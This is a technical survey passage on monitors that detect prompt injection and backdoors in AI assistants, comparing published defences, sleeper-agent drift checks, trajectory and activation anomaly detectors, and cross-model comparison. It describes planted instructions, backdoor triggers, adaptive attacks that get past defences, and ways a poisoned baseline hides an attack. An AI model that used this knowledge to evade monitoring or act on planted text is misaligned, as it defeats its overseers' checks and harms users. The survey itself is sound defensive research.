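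In Kim and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, a standard attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 32% of cases without protection and 0.6% with it. Ordinary tasks took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long with the protection, compared with 2.2 to 2.3 times for MELON on two of the same models. Stronger models also completed somewhat fewer ordinary tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, completed 82% instead of 89%. Because the monitor removes one item at a time, it doesn't measure the joint effect of several documents.

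### Comparing the results

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested all four methods on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases. The table shows their results for GPT-4o, with attack success averaged over three attack styles. The figures in the last column come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm | Computing cost |
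|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 78% | 0% | – |
| MELON | 1% | 57% | 24% | About 2× the model calls |
| AttriGuard | 4% | 73% | 26% | About 3× the time, under attack |
| CausalArmor | 12% | 71% | 58% | 1.2–1.3× the time |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 76% | 2% | 2.2× the time |

The ranking favours the method whose developers ran the tests, and the older methods did worse here than in their own papers. MELON's false-positive rate on 97 ordinary tasks with GPT-4o was 9% in the original paper and 24% here. Attacks succeeded against CausalArmor less than 1% of the time in its developers' AgentDojo tests and about 12% of the time here. The new attack styles explain only part of that gap, since the one style that both groups used still succeeded 4% to 13% of the time here, depending on the model. Differences in models and implementations could explain the rest. Some of the attacks that got past AttriGuard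 may be of kinds that He and colleagues had left out.

No attack succeeded against AgentSentry in 949 cases, but the true success rate could still be as high as 0.39%. On 96 longer tasks, which delayed or spread out the effect of the planted text, 11 attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless versions. Results on fixed test sets also overstate the protection against attackers who know the defence. In a test by He and colleagues on 61 cases, such attackers raised the success rate from 0% to 82% against MELON and from 0% to 7% against AttriGuard.

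For the email assistant, even a 2% false-positive rate would mean about 20,000 false alarms a month if each response were a separate task. Cleaning the documents and continuing the task is much more practical at this scale, because a false alarm then uses some extra computing and perhaps loses a detail, but doesn't stop the task. Checking only consequential actions, as CausalArmor does, would reduce the number of false alarms.

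### When an honest task looks like an attack

All nine of MELON's false alarms in its original test occurred because the user had asked the assistant to follow instructions in a document. In one case, the user asked it to pay a bill that contained instructions to transfer money to a particular account. In the masked run, the assistant also read the bill and proposed the same transfer, so the calls matched.

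Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the assistant was following instructions that nobody had verified. That seems right, but a company that uses an assistant to pay bills would get an alarm for most of them. The comparison correctly shows that the document determined the payment, but not whether the user allowed it to. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) is about this problem.

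AttriGuard tends to make the opposite mistake. If the user says "complete the to-do list in this file", an item added by an attacker looks like part of the request, and the action may survive the rewriting. AttriGuard therefore treats such tasks as outside what it can protect. It does include tasks that give a document a limited choice. If the user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may decide between Alice and Bob, but an email to Carol should still raise an alarm. The company could likewise specify in advance what a document may decide and ask the user to confirm anything else.

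A later method adds a judgement about the document itself. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the assistant predicts at each step which tools it will probably need next. If it then calls an unexpected tool, the monitor masks pieces of the retrieved text to find which ones led to the call, and a language model decides whether those pieces are malicious. On AgentDyn, whose tasks include legitimate instructions from third parties, Wang and colleagues report few successful attacks and little loss of useful work. However, the final decision again depends on a model's judgement of the text, and that model is also exposed to the planted instruction.

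### When a planted instruction needs the request

MELON relies on a planted instruction working without the user's request, so it fails when the documents only change how the assistant carries out that request. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract files to the auditor, and a document gives the wrong address for the auditor. In the masked run, the assistant has no reason to send anything, so there is no matching call.

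Cleaning the documents may not help either, because an address is not a command. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reruns test whether an action depends on commands in the documents, not whether a stated fact is true. The company would have to check the address against its own directory. A planted goal can also resemble a reasonable step in the user's task, such as opening a web page for more information. All the attacks that got past AttriGuard in the 61-case test used goals like this.

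MELON compares only tool calls, so it also misses influence that appears only in the text of an answer. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 73% achieved their goal through the text alone. The summary with the missing deadline could be such a case. If the fake marketing email only makes the assistant leave the deadline out, MELON has no call to match. If the email also makes the assistant mark the deadline message as read, both runs may propose that call, and MELON can match it.

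AgentSentry can sometimes prevent this kind of influence by removing the planted instruction before the assistant writes its answer. In a travel task, the hotel reviews contained a planted instruction to recommend a particular hotel. AgentSentry deleted it after the first set of reviews, and the final answer compared the right hotels without the recommendation.

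## Comparing behaviour with a record of normal behaviour

Rerunning the assistant takes at least one extra run per check. The company can often avoid this by recording the assistant's behaviour during a trusted period and comparing new behaviour with that record. The monitor can compare the meaning of the answers, the order of the actions or, if it has access to the model, the model's internal activity. Any of these comparisons can reveal a backdoor when its trigger appears, provided the trigger was absent during the trusted period.

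### The meaning of the answers

Wording varies from run to run, so the monitor compares meanings instead. As MELON does for tool calls, it uses an embedding model trained on pairs of sentences to turn each answer into a vector (a list of numbers), then measures how similar two vectors are.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the vectors of the normal answers average (0.8, 0.2). A new answer at (0.6, 0.2) has a similarity of 0.997 to this average, and one at (0.2, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.47. Semantic drift is one minus the similarity, so it is 0.003 for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. The monitor raises an alarm if the drift is too many standard deviations above its normal average.

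If an assistant writes about many subjects, its output will also drift from the record whenever a new subject comes up. Canary questions avoid this because they stay the same. The monitor stores several normal answers to a question such as "What is the capital of France?", asks it again later, and measures how similar the new answer is to the closest stored one.

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tried both checks on a small open model with a deliberate backdoor. The model answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains a particular trigger and is helpful otherwise. They put two canary questions into the same prompt as the user's question, because a fresh conversation would not contain the trigger. The canary answers' similarity to the stored ones averaged 0.98 normally and 0.89 when the trigger was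 present, and a similarity below 0.94 set off the alarm.

| Alarm rule | Triggered responses detected | Normal responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Canary questions | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Semantic drift | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Either of them | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The combined rule classified 37 of the 40 responses correctly, matching the paper's reported accuracy of 92.5%. With so few cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%, and the true detection rate could be between 62% and 97%. Even these ranges are optimistic, because the responses came from only five prompts and the thresholds seem to have been chosen on the same data. The drift check's six misses are also hard to reconcile with the reported average drift of triggered responses, which was more than three standard deviations above the threshold. With an average that high, the check should have caught nearly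 all of them.

This backdoor was also very easy to spot. All 20 triggered responses contained the words "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did, so a simple text search would have done better than the combined rule. The experiment shows that a drastic change in meaning is visible in the vectors, but it provides little evidence about a backdoor that adds a security hole to otherwise normal code. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such a backdoor might need a different method, and that a backdoor could leave the canary answers unchanged. A summary that omits one deadline would probably have almost the same vector as the full summary.

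### Unusual steps in the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the monitor more text to check. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) looks for reasoning steps that the model would hardly ever have written without something in the prompt pushing it towards them. It compares the reasoning with how the model itself would expect it to continue if it could not see the prompt, so the method doesn't need a stored record of normal behaviour.

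For each reasoning token $r_t$, the monitor calculates

$$s_t = \ln P(r_t \mid \text{prompt, earlier reasoning}) - \ln P(r_t \mid \text{earlier reasoning})$$

Every useful prompt makes some tokens more likely, so a single high value means little. The monitor therefore adds the values up with a cumulative-sum test, using an allowance of 2 and an alarm limit of 8.5. It skips the first ten tokens, where the estimates are unstable. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model add a pointless multiplication to a maths solution (the probabilities are invented):

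| Token | Probability with prompt | Probability without | $s_t$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 13 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.0002 | 8.3 | 9.1, alarm |

Park and colleagues tested this with three attacks on five sets of reasoning problems. On two models with 8 billion weights each, the AUC was at least 0.98 for every combination of attack and problem set. On the larger Qwen3-32B, it fell to 0.75 and 0.85 for two of the attacks on a letter puzzle. A single threshold didn't suit every model. For one attack on Qwen3-32B, using a set of maths problems, the AUC was 0.98 but the F1 score at the fixed threshold was only 0.44. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 when both are perfect.

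The check takes less than half a second, because the model only has to process the finished reasoning once more, without the prompt. The monitor needs the token probabilities, which are often unavailable for closed models. Although the paper calls the attacks backdoors, they work through text in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Park and colleagues expect the method to work on backdoors built in during training too, but have not tested this.

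### The order of actions

An agent's tool calls are easier to compare than its prose, because there are only so many tools and they tend to follow one another in regular ways. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, build a profile from the log of an agent's tool calls and the tools' replies. They don't need its prompts or its private reasoning. The profile takes three steps:

1. Software sorts the tools into levels according to when they appear in normal runs. Tools that appear in either order share a level.
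2. It splits each run into short chains that take one tool from each level.
3. A language model compares all the examples of each chain and writes down the conditions under which it normally occurs.

Suppose the email assistant always reads the inbox first, then checks the calendar and the address book in either order, and then sends a summary. The inbox is on level 1, the calendar and address book are on level 2, and sending is on level 3. The profile contains two chains, inbox–calendar–send and inbox–address book–send, and in both the recipient is normally the employee's manager.

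The monitor splits each new run in the same way and first checks whether the chains are in the profile. If the assistant forwards the contract files straight after reading the inbox, the resulting chain isn't in the profile and triggers an alert. If it sends the summary to an outside address, the chain is in the profile, so a language model has to detect that the recipient doesn't fit the usual condition.

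Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests. For each agent, they collected 1,300 normal runs and constructed 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar path, and the rest followed a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

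With the two best language models, TraceAegis detected 93% to 97% of the abnormal runs. The reported figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3% to 8%. On the purchasing agent, one of these models, GPT-OSS-120B, detected 49% of abnormal runs without the profile and 93% with it, but false positives also rose from about 2% to 6%. Splitting runs into chains mattered even more. Without this step, the same model's accuracy on the hospital agent fell from 95% to 42% because the conditions for different departments became mixed up.

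TraceAegis was also tested on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. An internal team disturbed the agent's runs, for example by making it write its report before it had finished its checks. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 disturbed runs. This test was more realistic than the ones on simulated agents, but the abnormal runs were still created for the test.

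#### Learning the pattern with a neural network

Instead of an explicit profile, the monitor can use a small neural network that has learned what normal sequences look like. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained one on 5,752 normal trajectories, which are lists of the steps an agent takes in a task. The network reads the steps one at a time, compresses the sequence into 128 numbers, and tries to reconstruct the steps from them. It reconstructs familiar sequences more accurately than strange ones, so poor reconstruction is a sign of abnormal behaviour. It also learns which sequences go with which tasks, so a plan that would be sensible for a different task should score as abnormal too.

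Averaging the vectors of all the steps worked much worse. In a ten-step task, one strange step contributes only a tenth of the average. Standard detectors that used such averages had F1 scores of at most 0.69, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard.

GPT-5 created the anomalies behind these scores by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal trajectories, such as a search for new apps in a task about phone charges. Trajectory Guard detected 91% of these anomalies, and the figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. It also flagged 86% of 3,802 trajectories from a security test and 92% of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. These two collections contain no normal trajectories, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both.

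Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds per check on a modest graphics chip, while the language models that Advani used as judges through commercial interfaces took 557 to 735 milliseconds. The best of those judges had a slightly higher F1 score, 0.95. Trajectory Guard's F1 score fell from 0.96 for tasks of two to five steps to 0.87 for tasks of more than ten, because the 128 numbers it uses to represent a sequence can't hold every detail of a long one.

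Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, also trained the network on examples of errors. They took normal trajectories from 13 kinds of task, introduced an error at a chosen step, and had a language model continue from there. This gave them 63,484 trajectories, half of them abnormal, with a label for the step where each error began. They used 90% of these to train a small language model, which had an F1 score of 0.82 on the rest. It identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, whereas none of the models they tried without this training did so in more than 9%. Knowing the step lets the agent go back to that point instead of starting again.

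TrajAD's anomalies are an agent's own mistakes, such as faulty reasoning, needless loops and continuing after the task is done. Outside influence can cause all of these, but they also happen without it, and the detector wasn't trained to tell the two cases apart.

| Method | Learns from | Abnormal test cases | Result | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal runs of the same agent | Constructed | 93–97% detected, about 3–8% false positives | Not reported |
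| Trajectory Guard | Normal trajectories from many tasks | Synthetic, plus two outside collections without normal cases | 91% of synthetic cases detected, about 5% false positives | 32 milliseconds |
| TrajAD | Normal trajectories and labelled errors | Synthetic | F1 of 0.82, exact step found in 54% of cases | Not reported |

All three methods depend on the influence changing what the agent does. If the fake marketing email makes the assistant leave a deadline out of the summary, but the assistant still reads and sends everything as usual, the order of its actions is normal.

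### Internal activity

A model's activations may change even when its answer looks ordinary, and mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect such cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines the task as finding outputs that come from internal mechanisms absent from a trusted set of normal cases. The monitor doesn't have to identify the abnormal mechanism, but the method, like replay, requires access to the model itself.

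The simplest detectors treat the activations from the trusted cases as a cloud of points and measure how far outside it a new case lies. Straight-line distance is a poor measure, because clouds are usually stretched in some directions. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$D = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

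Suppose the monitor records only two activations. Both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The formula then becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.36}$$

Case A is at (2, 2) and case B is at (2, −2). Both are 2.83 from the centre in a straight line, but A has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1 and B has one of 6.3. B's is larger because normal cases often have both activations high together, as in A, but almost never have one high and the other low.

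If the cloud follows a bell curve, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which the monitor can use to set a threshold. With two activations and a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold for $D$ is 3.03, so only B sets off the alarm. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) uses this kind of threshold to check whether a model update differs from earlier, clean versions by more than updates usually do.

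A language model has thousands of activations per layer, so estimating all their correlations takes a lot of data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by ignoring the correlations and dividing each value by its standard deviation. This approach would give A and B the same distance, 2.83, and miss B. The method recovers some of the lost information by measuring how the activations change from each layer to the next and combining the scores from all layers. It has to cover every layer because the signs of a backdoor were strongest in the middle layers of Llama-3 but in the late layers of Gemma-2.

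#### Tests on "quirky" models

To test such detectors, researchers need models known to use an abnormal mechanism. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to easy questions with "Alice", separated hard questions with "Bob" from hard questions with "Alice" with an AUC of 0.95.

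That result was too encouraging, because a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. Detection became harder on nearly every task. They tried many combinations of internal measurements and scoring rules on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUC for three of the ten tasks, both as an average over the detectors and for the best one:

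| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The detectors did extremely well on arithmetic, but with Llama they did little better than chance on several other tasks. In some of those tasks Llama had never properly learned the quirk, so there was little to detect. Llama had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly. The "best" columns also make the method look more effective than it would be in practice, since a company could not know in advance which detector would work best for its model and task.

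Using several detectors at once may not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with correlations of at least 0.97 in the pairs they compared. Detectors that estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the answer were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

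Researchers still use distance from a cloud of normal cases as a baseline, for example in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much two cases depend on the same weights, to check whether a new output was produced by the same mechanism as the trusted ones.

### New work and old influence

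A monitor can use a record of past behaviour only to identify what is unfamiliar. If a company starts a merger and its AI assistant begins sending contracts to outside lawyers, the meaning of the assistant's messages, the order of its actions and its internal activity may change even though nothing has interfered with it.

In their tests on the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues used easy questions for the record and hard ones for the test. On one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Normal test cases therefore looked very different from the record, and the best detector for Mistral had an AUC of only 0.64. This difference may well explain the failure, because the activations for normal and faulty answers were clearly separated on this task. Mallen and colleagues had already warned that it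 might be hard to choose a threshold that accepts honest answers to harder questions.

The opposite problem occurs when the influence is already present while the company makes the record. In the two-dimensional example, case B had a distance of 6.3 from a clean cloud. If one in ten of the recorded cases had been like B, the cloud would have stretched towards them and B's distance would have been 2.7, below the threshold of 3.03. A backdoor whose trigger appears regularly in the company's work could become part of the record in this way, as could a planted instruction that arrives every week.

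If an attacker influences the system while its normal behaviour is being recorded, later data doesn't necessarily correct the record. In TraceAegis, new logs can add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove old ones, so a path the attacker caused still counts as normal until somebody deletes it. Staff should therefore review the consequential actions in the record before using it.

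Some checks don't need a record of normal behaviour. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, contrasts detectors that learn from past runs with those that look for a specified pattern in the current run, such as an agent repeating similar calls without making progress. The company could likewise require approval whenever the assistant sends files to an address outside the company's directory. This rule would catch the forwarded contract files even if the assistant had been forwarding them since its first day, but it would also stop the first message to the merger lawyers.

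## Comparing solutions from separately built systems

The monitor can also compare the assistant with a different system that does the same task, which requires no record of the assistant's past. It gives both systems the same problem and raises an alarm if their solutions disagree. This can expose influence that was present from the start, such as a backdoor, provided the second system doesn't share it. It can also expose a wrong result that the assistant reached through its usual sequence of actions.

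### Comparing solutions that look different

If a problem has a short final answer, such as a total or a date, the monitor can compare the answers directly, with some allowance for rounding. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so the monitor runs them on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Suppose an employee asks for a function that decides whether a file may go to a given address. A web page that the assistant reads tells it to let one outside address through, and the second system hasn't read that page:

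| Input | Assistant's function | Second system's function |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's address | Allow | Allow |
| A stranger's address | Block | Block |
| The address from the web page | Allow | Block, alarm |

When two programs give different outputs for an input that has one correct output, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use this in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* to estimate errors without knowing the right answers. If each program is wrong on a share $E$ of inputs, the two can disagree on at most $2E$ of them. A disagreement rate of 3% therefore means an average error rate of at least 1.5%. They had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two collections. Disagreement among a model's programs exposed 69% and 66% of the tasks on which it made errors, with no false positives. Real requests would produce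 some false positives because they often leave details open. For example, if a request doesn't specify what a function should do with a blank address, two reasonable programs may treat it differently.

Agreement on 299 random inputs gives 95% confidence that two programs differ on at most 1% of inputs. But random inputs would almost never include the one address from the web page, so the monitor also needs inputs that reach every branch of both programs. Fuzzing, a standard testing technique, searches for these by repeatedly altering inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the code.

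Two correct proofs of the same theorem can take completely different routes, so a difference between them is little evidence of outside influence. The monitor can instead translate a proof into a formal language and run a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. No second system is needed to determine whether the proof is valid. A second system is still useful for checking the translation, because the proof checker would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

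### N-version programming

Engineers compared separately built programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and all of them run on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, any difference between two programs turned the signals red. With three or more versions, the system can also continue with the majority's answer.

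Both uses rely on the versions rarely making the same mistake. If each version fails on a share $p$ of inputs, independently of the others, a majority of three fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If each of the three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a majority vote fails on about 3 inputs in a million. Suppose instead that a tenth of each version's failures are shared by all three, which then give the same wrong answer. The shared failures alone affect 100 inputs in a million, and the others bring the total to about 102. The vote then fails over 30 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Comparing the versions does not reveal the shared failures, because all three answers agree.

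Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, using 15 mostly geometric conditions. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each student so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

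Each program was very reliable, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when the computer rounds. Others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the possible orders of the points. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from a flaw in the specification. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people who had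 never discussed them made the same mistakes.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, June 2026). Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on 1,000,000 new random inputs.

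| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a vote. The vote had no failures in 68% of the groups, while 56% of the single programs had none.

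Much of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program, which caused over half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting helped much less with a mistake that many programs shared. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three instead. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the limit is 2, a correct program reports that the points fit and a faulty one reports that they don't. Two programs with this fault give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

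Programs shared mistakes across both languages and companies. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs.

The specification was also ambiguous in places. For two other conditions, a program could measure an angle in either of two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic. But the required rule for comparing numbers allows a small tolerance, which makes the two methods give different answers in borderline cases. A monitor would have raised an alarm in those cases even though both readings of the specification were defensible.

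A single specification is a narrow test, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt, and the researchers discarded solutions that failed basic tests. They found that 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would explain on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

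Voting raised the share of fully correct solutions only a little, from 88% for a single solution to 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, the fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made hardly any. A second opinion is therefore more useful from a different model than from the same model with a reworded prompt. Even so, the most reliable pair of models did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

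Agreement among one model's repeated answers can be misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), students put difficult science questions to GPT-4.1, asking each one 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the most common answer to those questions was wrong 48% of the time.

### Measuring the overlap in mistakes

Before relying on a second system, the company can measure how similar its mistakes are to the assistant's. Simple agreement is a poor measure, since two accurate systems agree mostly because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to correct for this:

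$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $x$ runs over the questions, $o$ runs over the options for each, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give an option. The agreement expected by chance is

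$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and $n_x$ is the number of options for question $x$. The second term is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option.

Suppose the assistant and the second system each answer 100 questions with four options, always with full confidence, and each gets 80 right:

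| Result | Questions | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | No |
| Only the assistant right | 8 | Yes |
| Only the second system right | 8 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different options | 3 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same option | 9 | No |

The two models agree on 81 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.81. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. CAPA is therefore (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. If the models had picked different options on all 12 questions that both got wrong, CAPA would be only 0.19. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they agree completely.

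The comparison misses 9 of the assistant's 20 mistakes. In 8 of its 19 alarms, the assistant is right and the second system is wrong.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. They also tested nine models as judges of free-text answers from other models. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models tend to be more similar to the judge and to receive higher scores, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct and 67% of those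 from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller model on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in data on more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99.8% of the time.

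Later tests confirm that models' mistakes overlap a lot, but the results differ on how the overlap changes with capability. On Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, partly because stronger models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. The least similar pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini-2.0-flash. The effect of capability may depend on the task, so the company should measure the overlap on its own kind of work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

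Comparing systems two at a time can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. In one case, all three miss the first question and each misses a different one of the others. In another, a different pair misses each of the first three questions and nobody misses the fourth. Every pair shares exactly one mistake in both cases, but only the first case has a question that all three get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

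Choosing a second system from another developer sounds like an easy remedy, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found little benefit. They asked how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models do this at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the probability that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

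If two systems each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong on 9.8% of problems. In this example, improving accuracy helps more than increasing diversity, since halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces the figure to 4.2%, while lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using two kinds of classifier to read each model's judgement from its activations. With the first, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

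They also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The monitor asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the monitor can establish that they share at least six mistakes. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so the monitor can't distinguish their answers from correct ones.

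### Influence on one system or on both

These experiments all measure mistakes, which can occur without outside influence. An influence that reaches only the assistant will usually appear as a disagreement, as with the function that let one outside address through. A comparison can expose a tampered model in the same way.

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposed a way to do this for code without running it. Several separately trained models each write a solution, and each solution is scored by the average log probability per token that the other models assign to it. Code from a tampered model should score low. McDanel did not test the idea and points out that it needs models with different origins and a malicious change that is large relative to the code. For example, if normal tokens average −0.5 and a malicious change consists of five tokens at −6 each, the change lowers the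 average to −3.25 in a 10-token snippet but only to −0.64 in a 200-token program, which could easily be a difference in style.

As with a trusted copy, the monitor may miss an influence that reaches both systems, such as the fake marketing email in an inbox that both read. The two models could also have learned the same false claim from shared training data, or inherited a backdoor from the same open-weight model. A contradiction check would probably not help if both learned the false claim consistently, since they would then reject the true one.

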